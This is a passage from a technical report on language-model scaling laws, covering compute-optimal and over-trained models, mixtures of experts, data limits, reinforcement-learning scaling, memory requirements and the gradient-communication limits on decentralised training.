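Increasing compute fivefold, roughly a year's growth at the frontier, multiplies both parameters and tokens by about √5, or 2.2. The reducible loss falls by a quarter, but the total loss falls by only 2 per cent. The typical probability the model gives the correct next token rises from 13.9 to 14.4 per cent. This gain compounds over a passage, so the larger model gives a typical 100-token passage about 50 times the probability that the smaller one does.

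The returns diminish steadily. Halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute, or 2.4 years of growth at 5x a year. The 10,000-fold increase since 2020 would have cut it to about a fifth if developers had followed the formula and changed nothing else. Developers keep scaling partly because the gain is predictable, which is rare for research spending on this scale, and partly because small reductions in loss can still matter. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* that as loss gets lower, smaller reductions bring larger improvements in average accuracy on test questions. The formula has no point at which more compute stops helping, but developers still have to decide whether the next 2 per cent is commercially worth five times the money.

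Nobody has a settled explanation for why the loss follows a power law, as *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) acknowledges. One intuition is that text contains some common patterns and many rare ones, and each increase in scale lets the model learn rarer ones. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) objects that the Chinchilla formula has no theoretical basis, and reports that a small neural network fits the measured losses better. The formula is therefore most reliable near the conditions in which researchers have tested it. Hoffmann and colleagues themselves saw a slight bend in their results at high compute and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models.

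### Why developers train smaller models for longer

The compute-optimal split minimises loss for a given amount of training compute and ignores the cost of using the model afterwards. Running a model takes about 2N FLOP per token, so a smaller model is cheaper every time someone uses it. If users will process D_use tokens over the model's life, the developer should minimise

6ND + 2N·D_use

for whatever loss it wants to reach. This favours over-training, which means using more tokens per parameter than the compute-optimal ratio.

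By the re-fitted formula, a model half the size of the 72-billion-parameter model in the table can reach the same loss if it trains on 2.5 times as many tokens. Training then takes 26 per cent more compute, but processing each token takes half as much. The smaller model therefore uses less compute in total once users have put about 2.1 trillion tokens through it. By the same formula, a model below about 11 billion parameters cannot reach that loss however much data it gets, because the parameter term alone exceeds the target.

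Sardana and colleagues give a similar example, using the original Chinchilla constants. A developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model, and expects 2 trillion tokens of use, saves 17 per cent of total compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer. They also trained 47 models to see whether extra tokens eventually stop helping, and the smallest model's loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter. But formulas fitted only to ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters overestimated the benefit of the extra tokens, so reaching a given quality through extreme over-training takes more compute than the standard formula implies.

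Answering each question many times shifts the optimum further towards smaller models trained for longer. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. With fixed compute for answering, a model half the size gets twice as many attempts. Across eight sets of test questions, the best models were much smaller and trained for much longer than Chinchilla's rule suggests, and this still held after fine-tuning. The researchers fitted their scaling laws to models with fewer than a billion parameters, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size for frontier models.

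Over-training also suits slow networks. The half-sized model has half as many gradient entries to exchange at each step, although it may need more steps to process the extra tokens.

### Mixtures of experts

A mixture of experts changes the calculation because its total size and its compute per token can vary separately. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group to measure how much compute this design saves. They found that the saving grows with the training budget and as the model activates a smaller share of its experts. To test their formula for the saving, they compared a mixture with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active, with an ordinary model of 6.1 billion parameters. They trained both on the same trillion tokens, and the mixture performed at least as well with less than a seventh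 of the compute.

The near-equal split also holds for mixture-of-experts models, for which the best compute per token grew as C^0.51 and the best number of tokens as C^0.49. But at 10²² FLOP, the formulas imply that a mixture should use a little over half as much compute per token as an ordinary model and train on 1.8 times as many tokens.

*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) found that, for a fixed number of FLOP, predicted loss kept falling as models activated a smaller share of their parameters. This held up to the sparsest models in the study's range, in which 98.5 per cent of parameters were inactive for each token. On real hardware, those models run less efficiently because they need more memory and more communication between chips. When the researchers fixed the number of chips and the training time instead, a less sparse model did better. The best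 design therefore depends on the network as well as the number of FLOP, and a mixture-of-experts model tuned for one fast cluster may be a poor choice for scattered machines.

### When the text runs out

The compute-optimal rule requires 2.2 times as many tokens each year, and over-training requires even more. Developers who run short of text can repeat what they have, and each full pass is called an epoch. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises earlier experiments, reporting that about four epochs are almost as good as fresh text, that useful gains continue to roughly 16 epochs, and that gains end at about 40.

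*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes the usual way to put this into the formula, which is to replace D with an effective number of tokens. With U unique tokens and R repeats after the first pass,

D_eff = U + U·R*(1 − e^(−R/R*)),

where R* is a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. Setting R* to 15 roughly reproduces the pattern above. Four epochs are then worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, 16 are worth about 10.5, and no number of repeats is worth more than 16.

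Real training can do worse than this ceiling, because a model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that the Chinchilla formula is inaccurate here because it treats model size and data as separate penalties. A formula that lets the two interact fitted their results substantially better. They also found that randomly masking some of the input during training helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. That gain is useful, but it covers only about four months of growth in the demand for tokens, which rises 2.2x a year.

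### Does lower loss mean more ability?

The main objection to scaling laws is that they predict loss, while users care about what a model can do. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published data and found that performance on particular tasks followed a simple linear trend in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) notes that some abilities appear suddenly at a certain scale, some get worse with scale, and some get worse before they improve.

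There is also good evidence that loss reflects a model's ability. In the 47 models that Sardana and colleagues trained, loss closely tracked the average score over a wide range of tasks, though scores for single categories were noisier. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a 2025 finding that loss corresponds to ability even when scale, settings and design change, as long as the pretraining data stays the same. When the data differs, *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out, models trained with the same compute can perform differently.

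These findings are compatible because loss averages over every token in a body of text, and most tokens have little to do with any one task. A developer who uses five times the compute on similar data can be confident of a lower loss and fairly confident of a better model overall, but will find it hard to predict which abilities will improve. Comparing two companies' models by predicted loss is even riskier, partly because post-training can change performance substantially without any change in pretraining compute (*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, 2026).

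### Scaling reinforcement learning

Studies of reinforcement learning usually measure success on tasks directly, and success rates cannot exceed 100 per cent. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fitted an S-shaped curve instead of a power law:

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

R is the share of problems the model solves, R₀ is its starting value and R_max is its ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. The researchers accurately predicted a run's results on mathematics problems up to 100,000 chip-hours from its first 50,000. Their experiments, which took more than 400,000 chip-hours in total, showed that different training methods have different ceilings. Using more precise numbers in the model's final layer raised the ceiling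 from 0.52 to 0.61. Other popular changes mostly affected how fast the model approached the ceiling.

A larger model also raised the ceiling on performance, which is a reason to keep scaling pretraining. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that larger models learn more efficiently, but that this advantage levels off. At equal compute, a model with 32 billion parameters was ahead of one with 72 billion early in training.

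It is less clear that reinforcement learning has general scaling laws like those for pretraining. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) fitted laws for agents learning to play two computer games, and these accurately predicted the results of runs with up to 100 times more compute. In one game, though, the best model size sometimes fell as compute rose. The researchers argue from this that no such law will hold for every environment.

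Researchers also disagree about how much reinforcement learning improves models compared with other uses of compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used published results for OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from using 100 times more compute at the time of answering. An online version of the essay, *How well does RL scale*, also compares reinforcement learning with pretraining. Other estimates suggest that 100 times more pretraining gives about the same gain as 1,000 times more compute at the time of answering. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as answering-time compute, it would take a million times more reinforcement learning to match that increase in pretraining, which is one jump between GPT generations.

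That figure combines several rough estimates, and the one for reinforcement learning comes from two early models, o1 and o3. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that there is little data and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since then. It adds that reinforcement learning can teach a model tasks it could not do before with any amount of compute when answering. An exchange rate between the two kinds of compute leaves out that benefit.

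## How have model sizes and datasets changed?

The largest language models grew more than 6x a year from 2019 until 2022. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, and Google's PaLM had 540 billion in April 2022. All three are dense models, meaning that they use every parameter for every token. Google researchers had also built a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters by 2021, but it was a research model and did little arithmetic per token.

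Developers then stopped making dense models larger, mainly because Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that existing models had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on. BLOOM-176B, an open model from July 2022, had only about 2 training tokens per parameter in Epoch AI's data, compared with a compute-optimal ratio of around 20. Meta used much more data per parameter. Its largest Llama 2 model, released in July 2023, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. Nine months later, Meta released a Llama 3 model of the same size trained on 15 trillion tokens. The 405-billion-parameter model that followed was still a quarter smaller than PaLM.

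OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the sizes of their flagship models, so any figures are estimates. Unconfirmed reports put GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion total parameters. In December 2024 Epoch AI estimated, mainly from prices and speeds, that GPT-4o had about 200 billion and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. Either number could easily be off by a factor of two, but a large drop in size from GPT-4 is plausible because these companies were by then serving very large numbers of users, which favours smaller models.

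### Total size grew again, through mixtures of experts

The two sizes of a mixture of experts depend on how many experts it has and how many it uses. Suppose the parts that every token passes through hold S parameters, each of E experts holds e (counting its blocks in all layers together), and each token goes through k experts. Then

N_total = S + Ee

N_active = S + ke

Mixtral 8x7B, released by the French company Mistral in December 2023, has eight experts and uses two per token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists 47 billion total parameters and 13 billion active ones. The difference of 34 billion is the size of the six experts not used for a given token, so each expert holds about 5.7 billion parameters and the shared parts hold about 1.7 billion.

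Adding experts raises a model's total parameter count but leaves the active count almost unchanged. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how developers deliberately did this in a model built for a South Korean government programme. They increased the number of experts from 192 in the previous version to 256 while keeping 33 billion parameters active.

The largest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have grown quickly since 2025. *Kimi K2* (2025), by the Chinese company Moonshot, describes a model with 1 trillion parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one with 1.6 trillion and a smaller one with 284 billion. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached 2.8 trillion in July 2026, of which Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page lists 104 billion as active. The launch announcement (Kimi, 2026) calls it the first open model of that size.

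Developers elsewhere have built similar models. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes an American model with 400 billion parameters. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Mistral trained its trillion-parameter Large 4 on 4,000 chips over about two months. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral trained the model for another three weeks before releasing the weights in late October.

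The table adds three earlier models from Epoch AI's data (DBRX, Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-V3) and Marin 535B, whose training run is described below.

| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
| DBRX | March 2024 | 130 billion | 36 billion | 27% |
| Hunyuan-Large | November 2024 | 390 billion | 52 billion | 13% |
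| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| Trinity Large | early 2026 | 400 billion | 13 billion | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| A.X K2 | August 2026 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% |
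| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 4.9% |
| Marin 535B | November 2026 | 535 billion | 23 billion | 4.3% |

The share of parameters used on each token fell from more than a quarter to about 5 per cent during 2024, and has stayed between 3 and 5 per cent since. As a result, active parameter counts have grown as models have become larger. Kimi K3 has more than three times as many active parameters as Kimi K2, but it still uses fewer on each token than GPT-3 did in 2020, and about a fifth as many as PaLM. From PaLM to Kimi K3, the largest published total parameter count grew about 1.5x a year, far more slowly than before 2022.

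Moonshot made the jump because open developers had been improving reinforcement learning and other later stages of training while most of their models stayed at around a trillion parameters. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* summarises the company's argument that applying similar methods to base models of similar size would give similar results, and that the gap to the best closed models would widen.

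Other models have used more training compute than these. By the 6ND rule, pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the compute for Llama 3 405B and a fiftieth of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. The largest closed models may well have more active parameters than any model in the table.

### Datasets grew faster than active size

Recent open-weight models are trained on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, according to *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026). The top of that range is about 130 times the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3, or growth of 2.3x a year over six years.

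Epoch AI gives a higher rate of 3.7x a year for language datasets. Its data go back to 2010, when one notable model used only 6.4 million words, so the rate includes a long period of growth from very small datasets. Epoch's dataset size also counts each example once, however often it is used in training (Our World in Data, 2025), whereas D in the 6ND rule counts every pass. The difference has usually been small. For example, Epoch's entry for the first 65-billion-parameter Llama model gives an average of 1.09 passes over its data.

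More tokens and fewer active parameters together mean a much higher ratio between them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that tokens per active parameter have grown 3.1x a year since 2022. The choice of denominator matters a great deal here:

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-176B (2022) | 0.38 trillion | 2 | 2 |
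| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 2 trillion | 29 | 29 |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 15 trillion | 214 | 214 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 15.5 trillion | 16 | 484 |
| Trinity Large (2026) | 17 trillion | 43 | 1,310 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 32 trillion | 113 | 2,460 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 33 trillion | 21 | 673 |

DeepSeek trained both generations of its flagship on about 20 tokens per total parameter, as it more than doubled both the total size and the data between them. Tokens per active parameter rose from 400 to 673 in about a year and a half, or roughly 1.4x a year. This is well below Epoch's trend, which suggests that much of the earlier rise came from the one-time switch from dense to mixture-of-experts models. Smaller models still reach much higher ratios. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash, which has about a quarter as many active parameters as V4-Pro,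 on almost as much text, presumably to make it cheap to run.

The compute-optimal ratio of 20 comes from dense models, and a mixture-of-experts model learns more than a dense model with the same number of active parameters. A ratio of 673 therefore doesn't mean that such a model is over-trained 34-fold. The Marin run gives a way to estimate the size of this effect.

### A worked case: Marin's 2026 run

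Marin is an open project that began at Stanford University and now employs its full-time engineers through Open Athena, a non-profit. It publishes its code, data recipe and training curves while a model is still training. Its largest run so far used chips donated by the foundation of NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gave the planned finishing date as 1 December, but *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that pretraining finished on 5 November.

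The model has 23 billion active parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (2.3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.8 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

D/N_active = (1.8 × 10¹³)/(2.3 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 780 tokens per active parameter.

Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, describes a plan to train on 18.75 trillion tokens using about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The rule gives 2.6 × 10²⁴ for that many tokens, and attention could account for the difference. That is about a fifteenth of the compute used for Llama 3 405B, although the model has more parameters in total.

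Under the re-fitted Chinchilla formula, the best dense model for the same compute would have about 150 billion parameters and be trained on 2.7 trillion tokens. Marin used less than a sixth as many active parameters and almost seven times as much text. But Tian and colleagues tested a mixture-of-experts model that activated a similar share of its parameters, and it matched a dense model seven times its active size. If the same holds for Marin, it is comparable to a dense model of about 165 billion parameters, trained on around 110 tokens per parameter. It would still be over-trained, but by a factor of about five instead of 40. The comparison is rough, because the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with training compute.

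An earlier Marin model, Snowball, went much further. It has 67 billion parameters, about 2 billion of them active, and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, or about 5,000 per active parameter. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that, before any post-training, Snowball beat the project's older 32-billion-parameter dense model on the tests used when the older model launched, with a tenth of the training compute. Some of the improvement probably came from better data and methods.

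The deadline shaped the design of Marin 535B as much as scaling laws did. The team had 768 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips from mid-July and wanted a finished model by December, which left about 80 days for training after preparation and a safety margin. According to Dial, the team's main consideration was how fast the chips would run each design, ahead of how efficiently it learned in theory. Each week the team asked whether another week of tuning would produce a better model by December than launching immediately. It also stayed close to the designs of two earlier mixtures, which had both finished within 1 per cent of their predicted loss, because a failed run would have been worse than a slightly weaker model.

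The 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, spread over 80 days, comes to about 470 trillion FLOP per second for each chip. That is only slightly more than Meta got from each H100, although a GB200 has about two and a half times the peak speed. Sarkar and colleagues found that mixtures with many small experts are harder to run efficiently. Marin's model has 384 experts and sends each token to eight of them, plus two that every token uses.

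The same speed, combined with Franzen's figures for Mistral Large 4's hardware, gives a rough estimate of the model's training data. At 470 trillion FLOP per second each, 4,000 chips would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in 60 days, enough to train 49 billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens. This assumes Mistral's chips ran as fast as Marin's, but the result is within Held's range for recent open models.

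### How much text is left?

Epoch AI estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public human text and projects that developers will use them all between 2026 and 2032, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. It counts only text good enough for training and allows for some repetition. The raw web is larger. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contains hundreds of trillions of words before filtering, though much of it is duplicated or of little use.

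The largest published training sets, at 40 trillion tokens, are equivalent to about an eighth of the stock. The time left depends on how fast datasets grow:

t = ln(300/40)/ln(r)

Here r is the growth factor per year. Growth of 2.3x a year, the average since GPT-3, would use up the stock in about two and a half years, in 2029. Epoch's 3.7x a year would use it up in mid-2028. The training data for DeepSeek's flagship models grew from 14.8 trillion to 33 trillion tokens in about a year and a half, or 1.7x a year. At that rate, the stock would last until about 2030. If the stock were three times larger, growth of 2.3x a year would use it up only 16 months later. The early end of Epoch's window so looks unlikely for developers that publish their token counts, though closed developers may be using more.

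Open projects have less text to work with than these totals imply. For its latest run, Marin collected 152 open datasets containing 25.25 trillion tokens, most of them from a handful of organisations. It then removed 2.13 trillion tokens of duplicate documents and 14 billion tokens of documents that contained answers to test questions. That left about 23 trillion, only 28 per cent more than the model's 18 trillion training tokens. Some public data also disappears over time. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, regularly removes code from one of the largest collections when the code's owners opt out, so people who download the collection in different months may get slightly different data.

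### Repeating text and making more

When text is scarce, developers can train on good text more than once. Four passes over Marin's 23 trillion tokens would be worth about 85 trillion tokens of fresh text, according to the formula for repeated data. In practice, developers repeat some documents more than others. Marin sorted its documents by topic and quality into 200 groups, then ran more than 1,000 small training experiments to predict how often to draw on each group. Held says some documents are worth repeating many times, while others are poor but still useful because people will give the model messy text when they use it.

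Developers also generate synthetic text, usually by having an existing model rewrite web pages or produce worked problems and code. Arcee AI reports that more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens were generated for Trinity Large's 17-trillion-token dataset. Generating a token takes a third as much arithmetic as training on it, so a generator the same size as Trinity would need about 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP to produce 8 trillion tokens, only 16 per cent of the compute for the pretraining run. A larger generator would need proportionately more compute, and models usually use chips less efficiently when generating text than when training. But separate machines can generate text independently, without exchanging gradients.

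The main worry is model collapse, in which a model trained on other models' output may lose the rarer and more varied parts of human language. DeepSeek filters automatically generated and templated pages out of its web data for this reason. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Arcee's approach, because Arcee used text generated for training, whereas DeepSeek removes bulk text that websites happened to publish. But rewriting a page gives a model another version of the same facts, so 8 trillion synthetic tokens should not count as 8 trillion new tokens of human text.

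Reinforcement learning provides a third source of training data, since it trains the model on its own attempts at tasks. For Kimi K2, Moonshot first synthesised a large set of examples of software agents at work, then used reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments. Across training and evaluation of Kimi K3, it created 51.2 million sandboxes, which are isolated virtual machines where the model can run code safely. Text made this way can also be used in earlier stages of training. DeepSeek added data from agents' work to V4's training before post-training began, mainly to improve its coding.

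Good tasks are in short supply for reinforcement learning. A developer can generate as many attempts as its compute allows, but each task needs an environment and a reliable way to score the result. Feuer writes that very little high-quality reinforcement learning data is public, and that other new AI companies have bought closed datasets from brokers. This puts open and volunteer projects at more of a disadvantage than they face with ordinary text, much of which is free to download.

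Together, these methods make it unlikely that a lack of text alone will stop models from growing in the next few years. They also make data more expensive, because developers have to spend compute and engineering time on text they used to collect from the web.

### Memory grows with total size

Under common settings, the chips in a training run store the following for every parameter:

- 2 bytes for the parameter, in the short format used for most of the arithmetic
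- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the parameter, so that very small updates are not lost in rounding
- 8 bytes for the two running averages that Adam keeps

At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs 16 terabytes of memory, not counting the intermediate results of the forward pass. For a mixture-of-experts model, this figure covers all the parameters, not only the active ones.

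| Hardware | Memory | Largest model at 16 bytes per parameter | Number needed for 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-end consumer card (RTX 5090) | 32 gigabytes | 2 billion | 500 |
| Server with eight H100s | 640 gigabytes | 40 billion | 25 |
| Server with eight B200s | about 1,440 gigabytes | 90 billion | 12 |

The real limits are somewhat lower, since intermediate results also take up memory. By this count, Covenant-72B's 72 billion parameters would take about 1,150 gigabytes. That fits on the eight B200s each participant was asked to provide, but not on eight H100s.

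Mixtures of experts make the memory problem much worse for small machines. Kimi K2 does about as much arithmetic per token as a dense model with 32 billion parameters. Training the dense model would take 512 gigabytes of memory, which fits on one H100 server, while training Kimi K2 takes 16 terabytes, or 25 such servers. A company with a large cluster has plenty of memory and gains a lot from doing less arithmetic, but a volunteer with one card runs out of memory long before arithmetic becomes the limit.

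Developers can reduce the 16 bytes by using Muon, an alternative to Adam that keeps one running average per parameter instead of two, which brings the total to about 12 bytes. DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2, Trinity Large and Marin 535B used versions of it, mainly because it trains models faster or more stably. At 12 bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would still need 375 consumer cards. Storing the averages with fewer digits saves more memory, but even at 6 bytes per parameter the same model would need nearly 190 cards.

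Later stages of training run into the same limit. In *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, Feng and Bertoncini (2026) describe having to redesign parts of their company's training system because fully fine-tuning the model, which has almost 3 trillion parameters, strained computation, communication and storage. At 16 bytes per parameter, training Kimi K3 takes 45 terabytes of memory. Running the finished model with its parameters compressed to 4 bits each still takes about 1.4 terabytes, more than twice the memory of an eight-H100 server. Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more connected chips.

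Memory on consumer graphics cards has grown much more slowly than model size. NVIDIA's top gaming card had 24 gigabytes of memory in 2020 and 32 gigabytes in 2025, while the largest open-weight model grew from 405 billion parameters in July 2024 to 2.8 trillion two years later. Splitting a model across hundreds of cards solves the storage problem only if the cards can exchange results quickly enough, and a larger total size also increases the amount of data they must exchange.

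## How much must the nodes send one another?

In plain data parallelism, every node must exchange a full gradient at every step. Whether its connection is fast enough depends on how long the exchange takes compared with the calculation.

### Calculation time and exchange time

Suppose M nodes share a batch of B tokens, and each node sustains F FLOP per second. A model with N parameters takes 6N FLOP per token, so in each step a node calculates for

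t_calc = 6N(B/M)/F seconds.

To average the gradients efficiently, the nodes divide the entries among themselves. Every node sends each of the others the entries that the other node is averaging, then sends out the averages it has worked out itself. Each half of the exchange involves sending almost one full gradient. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, show that nodes doing their own adding cannot manage with less. Combining M numbers takes at least M − 1 messages, and passing the result to the other nodes takes M − 1 more, which is about two per node. With b bits per entry and a connection of W bits per second, the exchange takes about

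t_send = 2Nb/W seconds.

Dividing one time by the other gives

t_send/t_calc = bMF/(3BW).

The model's size cancels out because doubling N doubles both the gradient and the calculation. On given hardware, a large dense model is therefore no harder to train over a slow link than a small one, provided each node has enough memory for it. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, found much the same in a simulation. A site needed 105 gigabits per second to spend half its time calculating for a model with 10 billion parameters, and 127 for Llama 3 405B, which is 40 times larger.

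Model size does not cancel out for a mixture of experts, because computation depends only on the active parameters while the gradient covers all of them, since the tokens in a batch together reach every expert. The ratio of communication to computation is therefore higher by a factor of N_total/N_active, which is 18 for DeepSeek-V3 and 27 for Kimi K3. This makes sparse models much harder to train over slow links, even though they save a lot of arithmetic in a data centre.

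### A ceiling on speed

A node can start sending the gradient for the top layers while it is still working on the layers below. At best, then, a step takes as long as the slower of the two tasks. Once that is the exchange, adding nodes no longer helps, because each node has less to calculate but just as much to send. This happens when the nodes' combined speed, MF, reaches

S_max = 3BW/b.

For a mixture of experts, the ceiling is lower by the same factor of N_total/N_active. The table gives the ceiling for a dense model, assuming batches of 16 million tokens (as in Llama 3 405B's training), 32 bits per gradient entry, and 400 trillion FLOP per second per H100.

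| Connection for each copy of the model | Highest total speed | Equivalent in H100s | Most compute in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home upload, 60 megabits/s | 9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s | 0.2 | 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Enterprise internet, 10 gigabits/s | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 38 | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Meta's cluster, 128 links of 400 gigabits/s | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 192,000 | 6.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

With 16,384 chips, Meta was far below its ceiling. The 128 chips in each replica held different parts of the model and could exchange their parts of the gradient in parallel, which would take about half a second of a six-second step. Volunteers using this method over home connections would be slower than a single H100, however many joined.

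Epoch AI's estimate of 5,000 years for a model like DeepSeek-V3 comes from the same arithmetic. With batches of 63 million tokens, the run takes 235,000 updates. The eight days for each one is the time that a 60-megabit link needs to send

2 × (6.71 × 10¹¹) × 32 ≈ 4.3 × 10¹³ bits.

The example is slightly unrealistic. At 16 bytes per parameter, a copy of this model needs 17 servers with eight H100s each, and anyone who owns those can probably afford a faster connection. But even at 10 gigabits per second, the exchanges would take 32 years.

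### The training text is cheap to send

At four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens of text take up 60 terabytes. Each node has to receive only its own share, and only once. With 1,000 nodes, each share is 60 gigabytes, which a 60-megabit-per-second link can carry in a little over two hours.

Gradients are much larger and have to be sent at every step. One 32-bit copy of a trillion-parameter model is 4 terabytes, and each exchange involves sending the equivalent of two copies, so after eight steps a node has sent more data than the entire training text. Over a whole run on D tokens, a node sends

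2Nb × D/B = bC/(3B) bits,

where C = 6ND is the training compute of a dense model. For Llama 3 405B, this comes to about 3 million terabytes per replica, some 50,000 times the size of its training text.

The formula leaves few ways to reduce the traffic for a given amount of compute. The nodes can send fewer bits per entry or skip most of the exchanges, as in the DiLoCo method. They can also split the model between them and pass intermediate results along a pipeline instead of exchanging full gradients. The only other option is a larger batch, which leaves the exchange itself unchanged.

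### How large can a batch be?

The gradient from a batch is an estimate of the slope over all possible text, and the variance of its random error shrinks in proportion to 1/B. While batches are small, doubling the batch halves the number of steps needed to reach a given loss, with no extra text. Eventually the estimate is accurate enough that more tokens add little. The critical batch size marks roughly where this happens. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, describe the trade-off with a formula that fits their training runs well except at very small batch sizes:

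D = D_min(1 + B/B_crit)

K = K_min(1 + B_crit/B)

Reaching a given loss takes at least D_min tokens and at least K_min steps. At the critical batch size, a run needs twice each minimum. With a batch four times larger, it needs 5 D_min tokens and still takes 1.25 K_min steps. Since the nodes exchange gradients once per step, they must exchange them at least K_min times, however much hardware and text they have.

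Newer experiments link the critical batch size to the amount of training data, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had linked it to the model's loss. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and varied model size and data separately. The critical batch size grew roughly as D^0.47, where D is the amount of training data, and was almost the same for larger models trained on the same amount of data. Bergsma and colleagues found growth of about D^0.5 with a different training setup.

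The two teams' results agree only on the rate of growth, because the teams define "critical" differently. Zhang and colleagues mean the batch size that requires 20 per cent more tokens, whereas Bergsma and colleagues mean the one that requires 100 per cent more. By the formula above, the first is about a fifth of the second.

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured how the critical batch size changes during training. They took saved copies of two open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, from various points in training, and trained each copy on another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes to find the largest that did not noticeably raise the loss. The critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at about 17 million tokens for both models. The team then trained a 1-billion-parameter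 model, doubling the batch size twice along the way, and reached a slightly lower loss in 43 per cent fewer steps. Nodes that exchange gradients at every step would therefore send 43 per cent less data. The researchers also found that a common shortcut, estimating the critical batch size from gradient noise, gave values several orders of magnitude too low.

A related measure is the optimal batch size, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed number of tokens, D. Schaipp (2026) finds in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* that it grows as D^0.57 and does not depend on model size. Other published exponents range from 0.38 to 0.69, and Charles and colleagues get only 0.28 for compute-optimal models, so predictions for much larger runs are uncertain.

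Schaipp's formula is better supported for small runs, and it shows that small models have the same problem. Epoch AI calculates that nodes with 60-megabit links could exchange gradients within ten minutes if the model had no more than about 600 million parameters. The compute-optimal dataset for a model of that size is 12 billion tokens, and Schaipp's formula gives a batch size of about 340,000 tokens. Training would therefore take about 35,000 steps, and at ten minutes each the exchanges would take more than eight months. A single H100 could do all the computation for the run in 30 hours.

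### Better optimisers and sparser models

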